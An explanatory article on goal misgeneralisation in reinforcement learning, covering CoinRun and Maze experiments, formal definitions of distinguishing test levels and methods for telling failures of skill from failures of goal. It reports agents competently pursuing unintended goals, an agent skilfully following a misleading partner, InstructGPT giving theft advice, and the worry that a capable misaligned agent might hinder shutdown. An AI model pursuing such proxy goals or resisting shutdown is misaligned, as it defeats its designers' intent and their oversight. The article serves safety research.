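# Test environments that separate a failure of skill from a failure of goal

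## Two ways a trained agent can fail in a new environment

In goal misgeneralisation, a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. After training, they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared chasms, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

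An agent that could no longer jump properly would also have missed coins, and it might have scored about the same. Researchers build test levels to find out whether an agent lacks the skill or is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Agents, rewards and levels

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. The program is the *agent*, and the world it acts in, here a game, is the *environment*. At every step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the picture on the screen), and a rule called the *policy*, usually a neural network, turns what it has observed into the next action. The environment also returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step. One attempt, from the starting position until the level ends, is an *episode*, and the rewards of an episode add up to its *return*. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, which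 Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where s₀ is the state in which the episode starts, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and R is the reward function.

The reward shapes the policy only during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that after training, the agent's actions depend on whatever the network has come to compute. A network that computes "go to the coin" and one that computes "go right" earn the same return as long as the coin is on the right. Reaching the coin is the *intended goal*, because it is rewarded and the designers want it. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour on most or all training levels but not in general.

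A *level* is one instance of an environment, such as a single maze with its walls, start and objects. An agent that trains on only a few levels can succeed by memorising moves. Designers usually prevent this with *procedural generation*, in which a program makes random choices to build each level and can always produce more. Most tests of goals start from Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One of these games, CoinRun, varies the platforms, crates and obstacles between levels but always places the coin at the far right.

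An agent may memorise its training levels instead of learning skills that transfer to new ones. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, the agents seemed to become competent at the first several. Randomising the sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. With random training levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 of them before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. A test of goals requires agents whose skills generalise, because an agent that has memorised a route will fail as soon as something moves, and that failure is no evidence about its goal. Koch and colleagues therefore trained most of their agents on 100,000 levels.

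The generator's settings define a *distribution* of levels, and the simplest test draws new levels from the same distribution as the training set. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, used this test and found noticeable overfitting even with 16,000 training levels. But new levels from the same distribution also have the coin on the right, so however many levels an agent passes, we can't tell whether it is pursuing the coin or the wall. Telling these goals apart requires *out-of-distribution* levels, which come from a different distribution than the training levels.

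A random generator alone gives the experimenter little control for this purpose, because a single seed number fixes everything in the level at once. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that purely procedural environments limit the precision of research, and recommend combining random generation with factors that the experimenter controls directly. Tests of goals work this way. The experimenter leaves the generator running, picks one element that accompanied reward in training, such as the coin's position, and varies it independently of reward. The result is a *decorrelated test*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally defines the shift from training levels where the two goals mostly agree to later levels where they mostly conflict.

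### One score, two failures

In a *capability failure*, the agent performs poorly at test time because it no longer acts competently towards any goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it acts competently towards a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate both with CoinRun in their conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They first change the contrast of the agent's input image, which makes the agent incompetent even though the coin has not moved. When the image is clear but the coin has been moved, the agent plays the level well but fails to get the coin.

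The usual measure of generalisation, the gap given by average performance on the training levels minus average performance on the test levels, cannot distinguish a failure of skill from a failure of goal. Kirk and colleagues list some of its other defects, for instance that an agent acting at random in both places has a gap of zero. The problem can be illustrated with two imaginary agents in CoinRun levels where the coin is worth 10 points and lies in a random place. One agent always heads for the coin but falls into a chasm on half of its attempts. The other never falls, but it always runs to the far wall and bumps into the coin on the way in half of the levels. Both average 5 points. Even in ordinary CoinRun, according to Cobbe and colleagues, a policy that trains with its view of the game blanked out scores about 5 out of 10, so a middling score reveals very little about what an agent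 has learned.

We can distinguish the two agents by recording where they went. Koch and colleagues counted an episode as a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and as a failure of goal if it reached the end of the level without getting the coin.

The 2022 version of their paper illustrates the contrast with a small grid on which a policy has learned to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If the experimenter moves the goal, a policy with the wrong goal walks reliably to the square where the goal used to be. If the experimenter moves the start, a policy that has memorised its route gets stuck. A robust policy reaches the goal in both cases. The experimenter needs to move the start too because a memorised route from the old start also ends at the old goal square, so an observer who moved only the goal would mistake memorisation for the skilled pursuit of a wrong goal.

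None of this requires a goal to be written down inside the network. Koch and colleagues borrow the "intentional stance" from philosophy, under which an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring the ability out. Otherwise, the paper counts the case as a capability failure. To call a competent run to the wall a failure of goal under this stricter definition, one would also want to know that the agent could quickly learn to fetch a coin from the middle of a level.

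How cleanly the two failures can be separated is debatable. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed replacing the single scale of robustness with two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, but conceded that neither had an obvious measure. In the discussion below it, a commenter asked why any failure of skill could not count as a failure of goal if the goal is described as "maximise reward". The person who replied granted that behaviour alone does not divide neatly into what an agent wants and how well it plans, but added that people usually have more evidence than behaviour and can run further experiments, such as retraining the system a little and watching what changes. That seems right at least for games, where an experimenter can generate as many more levels as needed.

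### Why the difference matters for safety

Koch and colleagues argue that incompetence can do only limited harm because the worst case is an accident, such as a self-driving car that fails to brake, though such an accident can still be fatal. They argue that an agent with intact skills and the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes, and that it becomes more dangerous as its skills improve. Their claim about agents with the wrong goal has some experimental support.

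Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned in training to follow a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and earned negative reward. This was worse than the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

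Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always an improvement. For some systems, it may be better to become thoroughly confused in a new situation than to stay competent while pursuing the wrong objective, since a sufficiently capable agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down.

The two failures may also change differently as models grow. One participant in the discussion of *2-D Robustness* guessed that capability failures would fade and goal failures would get worse. Koch and colleagues mention a counterpoint, which is that when the intended reward is hard to predict, a larger model may be better able to represent it and so have less need of a proxy.

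The question has become more complicated for current systems because developers train them in several stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list pre-training on text, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and note that developers intend some stages specifically to shape a system's values. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show training producing a wrong goal, and that these examples therefore provide little information about how likely this failure is in practice.

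### A wrong goal and a wrong reward

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with a mistake in the reward itself. Suppose the designers of CoinRun had wanted the agent to fetch coins but had mistakenly written a reward for touching the right-hand wall. An agent trained on that reward would also run past a moved coin, and its behaviour would look the same as the real CoinRun agent's. But the two agents would score differently on the rewards that trained them. On the test levels, the agent with the faulty reward would get full marks, while the real agent gets nothing whenever it misses the coin. Koch and colleagues make the same distinction in the 2022 version of their paper, where unintended behaviour scores highly under a misspecified reward but poorly when the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

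Shah and colleagues call a failure *specification gaming* when it comes from incorrect feedback. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback was correct but consistent with more than one goal. Hubinger and colleagues introduced two related terms. *Outer alignment* is agreement between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on, and *inner alignment* is agreement between that objective and the one the trained system pursues.

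The test by score works only if someone can say what the reward would have been. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked about stealing from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, and it had learned the goal of being informative whatever the request. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rated the advice highly, and then the fault would lie in the feedback. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. Games avoid this problem because the reward is code that anyone can run on the test levels.

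### From thought experiment to test levels

Worries of this kind go back at least to online discussions in 2016. The explicit split between skill and goal dates from June 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues described a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They gave the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. All doors are red during training, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" are the same objective there. In a new environment with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate just as reliably to the red objects. Their main concern was *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that serve some internal objective. Later authors dropped that requirement, because an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without any such search.

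Mikulik's note followed at the end of August 2019. Within a month, Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had each proposed an environment that could show the failure in practice. Hubinger proposed a maze in which the exit marker moves elsewhere at test time. Barnett's environment had chests that give a reward and keys that open them, with keys scarce in training and plentiful afterwards.

The experiments came in 2021, from a group that had met through AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced them on the forum LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr is Koch's user name). They had adapted both 2019 proposals to Procgen games, alongside CoinRun, and hoped to convince machine-learning researchers outside the alignment community that the problem exists. They then called the phenomenon an "objective robustness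 failure", after a term that Hubinger had introduced in 2020. The 2022 version of the paper switched to "goal misgeneralisation", a name that Rohin Shah had suggested, partly to prevent confusion with reward misspecification and partly so that the field would not have two names for one thing. Brown and Young still use the newer name, applying it to an agent that "performs competently but pursues unintended goals" on inputs outside its training distribution.

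## What theory requires of such a test

Moving the coin does not always produce a useful test level. If the only route to the end runs over the coin's new position, an agent that heads for the end will collect the coin anyway. If the jumps on the way are too hard, an agent that heads for the coin will fail to reach it. A test needs levels on which the two goals lead to different results, and a way to recognise competent behaviour even when it serves a goal nobody intended. Researchers have proposed formal definitions for both.

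### Levels that tell two goals apart

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* sorts levels by how badly an agent can do on the intended goal while doing as well as possible on the proxy. Write R for the reward function of the intended goal and R′ for that of the proxy. The expected return of policy π in level θ under R is V^R(π; θ). Later rewards count for less, because every further step multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

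$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R'}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *possibly C-distinguishing*, for some number C ≥ 0, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C:

$$\exists\,\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V^{R'}(\pi';\theta): \quad V^{R}(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C$$

When C is 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger C, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy reduces the return, but never by more than C. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a piece of cheese worth 1 point is a hundred steps away. Discounting reduces its value to about 0.00003, so an agent that ignores it loses almost nothing by this measure.

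The definition is asymmetric because it compares policies that are optimal for the proxy against the intended goal, but not the reverse. In a maze where the only corridor to the top-right corner has cheese halfway along it, an agent that heads for the corner must pass over the cheese, so it gets a full score for the intended goal. An agent that heads for the cheese may stop there and never reach the corner. The level still counts as non-distinguishing, because the paper is about training and the reward in this level gives no signal against heading for the corner. A tester could still learn something from an agent that stopped at the cheese, but only by looking at its path, since both agents get the same score.

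The definition includes the word "possibly" because one bad policy is enough to satisfy it. Other policies that are equally good for the proxy may happen to collect the cheese on the way, so an agent that pursues the proxy may still score well.

The same paper uses these classes to define a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*. A level is C-distinguishing with probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment, and is otherwise non-distinguishing. The most concerning case has α near 0 and β near 1. In Langosco and colleagues' fixed-coin experiments, α was 0. The paper proves that ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place when α is small enough. For someone testing a finished agent, β matters more because non-distinguishing levels raise the score of an agent with the wrong goal without adding evidence about what it pursues.

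Two of the framework's assumptions also matter for testing. The first is that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels. The paper concedes that it may be misspecified in these corner cases, which training may never have exercised. The second is that the policy sees the whole level. An agent with a narrow view might sensibly start its search for cheese in the top-right corner because it has always found cheese there. If the tester hides the cheese from view, this search will look like pursuit of the corner.

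### A five-by-five example

A small grid shows how much "possibly" can conceal. Take an open grid of 5 by 5 squares. The agent starts at the bottom left and moves one square up, down, left or right at a time. The intended goal pays 1 point for cheese, and the proxy pays 1 point for reaching the top-right corner. The episode ends at the corner, and passing over the cheese on the way does not end it. A shortest path to the corner consists of four moves up and four moves right in any order, so the number of shortest paths is

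$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

All 70 shortest paths are optimal for the proxy. If the cheese is in the centre, a path that collects it must go up twice and right twice in its first four moves. There are 6 ways to do that and 6 ways to finish, so 36 of the 70 paths (51%) collect the cheese. If the cheese is in the top-left corner, only the path that goes straight up and then right collects it (1.4%). The table gives the number of shortest paths through each square.

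| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 (corner) |
| Row 4 | 5 | 16 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Row 3 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 15 |
| Row 2 | 35 | 40 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Bottom row | 70 (start) | 35 | 15 | 5 | 1 |

Cheese on any of the 23 squares other than the start and the corner makes a distinguishing level, because at least 30 of the 70 paths miss it. The definition treats the centre and the top-left corner alike, since levels with cheese on either square are C-distinguishing for exactly the same values of C. Both squares are four steps from the start, so a perfect cheese-seeker earns the same return in both levels, and an agent whose path misses the cheese earns nothing in either.

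The two levels differ greatly in the strength of the evidence they provide. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent always goes for the cheese or picks a shortest path to the corner at random. If the agent collects cheese from the top-left corner, the odds that it is a cheese-seeker rise by a factor of 70. If it collects the cheese once in the centre level, the odds rise by a factor of 70/36, or a little under 2. Even if it does so in six independent runs, they rise by a factor of only about 54. A single miss in either level would rule out a perfect cheese-seeker, but real agents sometimes make mistakes.

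A high β does not solve the problem. If the generator places the cheese at random on any square except the start, 23 of the 24 possible levels are distinguishing, so β is about 0.96. An agent that picks a shortest path at random still collects the cheese a third of the time, because its path covers 8 of the 24 squares.

The rate also depends on how the agent chooses between equally good moves. An agent that tosses a fair coin between up and right, whenever both are open, passes through the centre 37.5% of the time and through the top-left corner 6.25% of the time. It has the same goal and skill as the agent that picks among whole paths. The rate would also change if touching the cheese ended the episode, as touching the coin does in CoinRun. A perfect corner-seeker would then have to go around the cheese, and only the 34 paths that miss the centre would remain optimal in the centre level.

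In a better level, the cheese is off every shortest path to the corner. If the agent started in the middle of the bottom row, any of the ten squares in the two left-hand columns would meet this condition. An agent that went left to fetch the cheese would take longer to reach the corner, which is the proxy goal.

### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* have studied a closely related problem. They try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. One environment is generally not enough, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the causes of this ambiguity into two kinds.

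Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity *representational unidentifiability*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which behaviour is best. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states chooses exactly as it would with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial because it mostly concerns the units in which the observer writes the reward.

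The other kind, *experimental unidentifiability*, is the one that affects tests of goals. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the observed behaviour is optimal for both. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this requires no detour. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations, though more observation of the same grid cannot. In one new layout, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

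Each environment rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps those that survive all of them. If K(E, π) is the set of reward functions for which policy π is optimal in environment E, then after n environments the remaining set is

$$K = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} K(E_i, \pi_i)$$

Amin and Singh show that this set can shrink quickly if the observer has complete control over what each action does. The observer first pairs the states and lets the agent either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent changes its choice,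 and those odds give the state's value relative to the best and worst. With d states and a desired precision of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε).

Game designers rarely have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tried an observer who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. They hid a reward of 10 on one square and rewards of 1 on five others, and measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. Their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5. They then chose 25 mazes one after another, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and the error fell to about 0.27. With the better of two methods that drew mazes at random, the error was still about 0.97 after 25 rounds and seemed to have stopped falling. Amin and Singh suggest that the random mazes may have stopped providing new information. If this carries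 over to games, a few levels chosen to separate particular goals may be more useful than a large random sample.

A test still needs several environments when a person and the machine can interact. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a scheme in which the two act together, so the person can actively reduce the machine's uncertainty about the reward. But the ambiguity remains because they share only one task.

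These results are encouraging for testers, but they rest on the strong assumption that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward function in every environment the observer builds. A trained network in unfamiliar levels may not behave optimally for any reward function. The theory can therefore help identify an agent's goal, but it assumes that the agent pursues one competently. The fastest results also assume that the observer knows what the agent would do from every square. A tester normally sees only the paths the agent takes, which is a good reason to start it from many places.

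### When training leaves the goal open

The ambiguity that affects the observer also affects training. Langosco and colleagues connect Amin and Singh's work to goal misgeneralisation, which can arise when only the test situations separate the intended goal from the agent's own. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a formal result. The paper studies how to train a system to report honestly what it believes, but its treatment of goals is general.

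They define *goal-environment ambiguity* as the case where the training objective and another objective have exactly the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. The other objective *substantially diverges* from the training objective if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for the other objective does very poorly on the training objective.

The lemma concerns any training method that may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent one, such a method may output an agent that misgeneralises. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for the divergent objective everywhere. The two objectives have the same optimal policies on the training distributions, so this agent is also optimal for the training objective there, and the method may output it. On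 the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent does very badly on the training objective but remains perfectly competent at the other.

One example is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's judgements. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only on code with faults that the engineer would miss.

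The lemma shows that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not how often this happens. It assumes a method with no bias toward any of the agents that do equally well in training, and real methods do have such biases. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal in many cases, for instance because they depend on simpler features. In other cases the intended goal might be easier. The lemma does show that perfect performance in training cannot rule out a wrong goal, so an experiment is needed to check for one.

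Friedl and colleagues require the two sets of optimal policies to be equal, while *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* requires only that one contain the other. The corridor maze with cheese halfway along is therefore non-distinguishing but not ambiguous, because an agent can be optimal for the cheese without going on to the corner. The weaker condition would have been enough for the lemma, because the proof uses only one half of the equality, that any policy optimal for the other objective is also optimal for the training objective.

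Substantial divergence is the more useful idea for designing tests, because it covers every policy that is optimal for the proxy, not just one. None of the 23 distinguishing levels in the five-by-five grid meets it, since each square lies on at least one shortest path. The levels with the start moved to the middle and the cheese on the left do meet it.

### What counts as competent pursuit

Even with good levels, a tester still has to distinguish competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as misgeneralising its goal on new distributions if it is optimal there for some other objective and very poor at the training objective. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because Amin and Singh's constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so even an agent that wanders at random is optimal for some objective. The lemma avoids this problem by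 requiring the objectives to diverge substantially, which rules out a constant objective, but the definition has no such requirement.

Langosco and colleagues instead turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They take the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in contrasting this stance with physical explanation. A *device* is a system described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* is one described by what it is trying to achieve. Any system can be described either way, so the method looks for the description that better predicts its behaviour without being too complicated. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without looking ahead, is a long list of numbers,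 while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

To compare the two descriptions, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable each makes an observed path, or *trajectory*, τ. They average over all the goals that an agent might have, and separately over all the rules that a device might follow:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

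These two averages are the *agent mixture* and the *device mixture*. The weights η are *priors*, which express how plausible each goal R or device d is before anyone sees the behaviour. If agents and devices are equally plausible at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

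"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories in the new environment. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ if the policy is modelled as an agent pursuing a goal, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the policy is modelled as a device that maps inputs to outputs. The same calculation can rank the candidate goals, since each gains weight in proportion to how well it predicts the trajectory. A constant reward is not a problem for this test, because it makes all moves equally good and so predicts the trajectory no better than a device that moves at random.

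The method allows for mistakes. The model agent takes one of the best moves for its goal most of the time and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, a system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The method still classified it as an agent, because reaching the balloon was hard to explain otherwise. It classified a system that ran in circles as a device. A system that followed walls was also classified as a device, because "turn when there is a wall in front" is a simpler explanation than a goal of avoiding walls. When a system changed its goal halfway, the method classified it as an agent only after Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal.

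Langosco and colleagues checked their definition in a 20 by 20 gridworld. They used the wrong-goal, memorising and robust policies described earlier, along with a training case in which the goal had not moved. Every path began at a random square. The memorising policy moved at random for 50 steps, but if it crossed its old route, it followed that route from there. All the other policies took the shortest route to their goal. The middle columns of the table give negative log probabilities, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

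| Trajectory | Agent mixture (−log p) | Device mixture (−log p) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training case | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four as intended. The numbers for the capability failure are also easy to interpret. Fifty random choices among four directions have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, so neither description predicts the wandering any better than chance. (The rounded values 72 and 69 would give a probability of about 0.05 rather than 0.0674, a difference that rounding can explain.)

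Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on paths generated by rule rather than on trained agents. They made each path a clear case of its type. A neural network in an unfamiliar level might run well for a while, then hesitate and get stuck, and the check does not show how the method would handle such a mixture.

The result also depends on the priors. In the gridworld, the candidate goals were reaching the current goal and reaching any one of the accessible squares, including the old goal square. If the current goal had been the only candidate, walking to the old square would have looked like poor pursuit of it, and the agent description would have lost much of its advantage. The method can therefore find the proxy only if researchers include it among the candidates. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

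The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in the check could see only what kind of square lay ahead in the direction of their last move, so they could not follow a rule such as "go up in column 3". A device that knew its coordinates could walk to a fixed square by looking up a move for each position. Orseau and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which devices include all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. A device can then contain an interpreter that turns any goal into behaviour, so the agent description can beat the device description by at most the length of that interpreter, which is fixed. This matters in practice for CoinRun, because "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" is close to a reactive rule. With a rich enough set of devices, the test might classify the agent that runs past the coin as a device.

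To work out how an agent with a given goal would move, the researcher has to solve the whole environment for that goal, then repeat this for every other goal on the list. This is feasible on a grid of 400 squares, but Langosco and colleagues note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments. They mention training a new agent for each possible reward and recording what it does, but say this cannot be done in practice. For their Procgen agents, they relied on simpler signs, such as whether the agent reached the end of the level. The formal definition is most useful for clarifying what those signs stand for. It does not naturally cover systems of several agents.

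### The missing standard for low reward

The definition has another gap in its first condition, that test reward is low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. They note that Shah and colleagues also give no reference value, although two of their examples show the score of a random policy for comparison. Friedl and colleagues also require "very suboptimal" performance without giving a number. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does give one, the constant C, measured from the best possible return.

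Marklund and colleagues consider several reference values for return and find drawbacks in the usual ones. The best possible return does not separate a merely imperfect agent from a harmful one, because both fall short of it. The worst possible return is what a capable agent would get by trying to do damage, but the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a by-product of some other aim. The return from random actions is not a consistent baseline across environments, because random actions are harmless in some and destructive in others.

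They propose two reference values instead. The *baseline value* V∅ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designers want, and it is typically far lower, because people have usually arranged the world to suit themselves. Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

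In the paper's gridworld example, where people have already improved the situation and continue to do so, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less would be 0.5-catastrophic.

This scale suits deployments in which an agent can undo something valuable, but it fits most of the games badly. In CoinRun the coin is worth 10 points and everything else 0, so an agent that stands still gets the lowest possible score. An agent that runs past the coin earns less than it could have, but no less than if it had stood still. The agent that followed a misleading partner in Shah and colleagues' experiment is a better illustration of harm, because it earned less than it usually would have by doing nothing.

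A fixed fraction of the best score would not work as a standard either. In the five-by-five grid, an agent that picks a shortest path to the corner at random would pass a threshold of half the best score when the cheese is in the centre, but fail it when the cheese is in the top-left corner. A more useful comparison for a decorrelated test is the accidental collection rate, how often an agent that ignored the cheese would run into it by chance. An agent that pursues the cheese should collect it clearly more often than that, unlike one that is just heading for the corner.

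## Moving the rewarded object

The simplest decorrelated test moves an object that was always in the same place during training. Koch and colleagues did this with the coin in CoinRun and with cheese in a maze. In both games, the agent mostly went to where the object used to be.

The coins and cheese that the agent collects are harder to interpret, because it collects some of them by accident. Researchers have used three baselines to estimate how many, and the results do not fully agree.

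### The coin in CoinRun

The coin is worth 10 points and, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a level ends when the character touches it, dies or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps. Koch and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected but limits how much each update can change the policy. The agent's network saw only the pixels of the current screen and had no memory of earlier ones. The agent first met a misplaced coin after training, so it could not learn from its mistakes.

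To build the test levels, the experimenter changes only the rule that places the coin. The random layout, the character's start at the far left and the reward stay the same. Koch and colleagues put the coin at a random position that the character could reach. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, specify that they picked a horizontal position at random, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and dropped the coin from there until it landed on something solid. If both ends of the level count, there are 11 possible positions, including the old one by the wall, so about 9% of these test levels can't separate the two goals.

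The layouts of the test levels are also new to the agent, so an agent that misses coins might be struggling with unfamiliar terrain. Running the same layouts with the coin back at the wall would check for this. Test levels can also differ from training levels in ways experimenters don't notice. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Jacob Hilton, one of the creators of Procgen, pointed out that CoinRun exists in two slightly different versions. The CoinRun network whose inside the group inspected had trained on the original version, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, so the network was further from its training conditions than the group may have realised.

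For each test episode, the experimenter records whether the agent took the coin, reached the end without it, or did neither because it died or got stuck. Touching the wall at the end doesn't end the level, so the experimenter has to track the character's position to know whether it got there.

When Koch and colleagues' agent ran past the coin to the end of the level, it still had the rest of its 1,000 steps to turn back. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way, and their paper *CoinRun* shows it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

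A lack of memory doesn't explain why the agent ignored the coin. An agent without memory can't go back for a coin that has left the screen, but in Armstrong and colleagues' example the coin was still on the screen. Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory and trained with a different algorithm, and it also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

Another example from Armstrong and colleagues shows a weakness in how the outcomes are usually interpreted. Their standard agent stays at the left of a level because there are monsters ahead. The coin lies just in front of the monsters, and an agent they had trained to pursue the coin jumps straight to it. Koch and colleagues' rules count the standard agent's episode as a failure of capability because the agent got stuck. But the monsters are an obstacle only to an agent trying to get past them, so at least some failures that look like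 a lack of skill may result from the wrong goal.

### The cheese in the corner

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese at a random spot. Koch and colleagues changed the training levels this time, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and used the original game as the test. The agent ignored the randomly placed cheese and went to the upper right corner as usual. (The running text of the 2021 paper twice has it going to the lower right corner. This must be a slip, because the caption of the paper's own illustration and the forum post both have the upper right.)

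The rate of accidental collection is easier to calculate in this game than in CoinRun. The maze generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. An agent that heads straight for the corner therefore has only one path, unlike in the open five-by-five grid, and it collects the cheese only if the cheese lies on that path. If the path covers 30 of the 150 squares where the cheese might be, the accidental collection rate is 20%. A tester can calculate this rate for every level in advance, or use only levels where the cheese is off the path.

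In CoinRun, the route to the end of the level passes nearly every place the coin might be. Whether the character touches the coin depends on details, such as whether it is jumping at that moment, that are hard to predict without running the agent.
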